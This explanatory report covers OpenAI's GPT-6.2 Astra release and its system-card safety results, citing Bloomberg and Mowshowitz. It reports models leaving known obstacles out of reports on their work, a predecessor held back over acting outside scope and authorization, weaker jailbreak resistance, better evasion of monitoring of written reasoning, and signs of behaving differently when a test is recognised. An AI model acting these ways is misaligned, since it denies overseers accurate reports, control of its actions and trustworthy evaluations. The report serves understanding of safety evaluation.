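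OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) repeats that the company held back GPT-6.1 over concerns about how well it stayed "within scope and authorization" and how it reported its work to users. The article does not say whether the new model has the same base, so the model's results are not a clean test of the September plan.

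The safety test results for GPT-6.2 Astra were mixed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises them from the system card, OpenAI's published account of the tests. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, on most alignment tests, especially those involving long tasks with tools. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI also found that the new model was less resistant to jailbreaks. It adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests, but Mowshowitz reports that this solved only part of the problem.

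The comparison with GPT-6 Astra depends on how well that model behaved. OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many warnings of serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. But OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the warnings depended on such monitoring, part of the drop could reflect misconduct that went unnoticed. OpenAI calls alignment its main protection and uses monitoring as an additional layer whenever customers run the model with tools.

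According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra can evade monitoring of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, and shows more signs of knowing when it is being tested. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores from such a model mean OpenAI is losing ground. The scores alone cannot show whether he is right, because a model that behaves better only when it recognises a test would get the same scores as one that had really improved.
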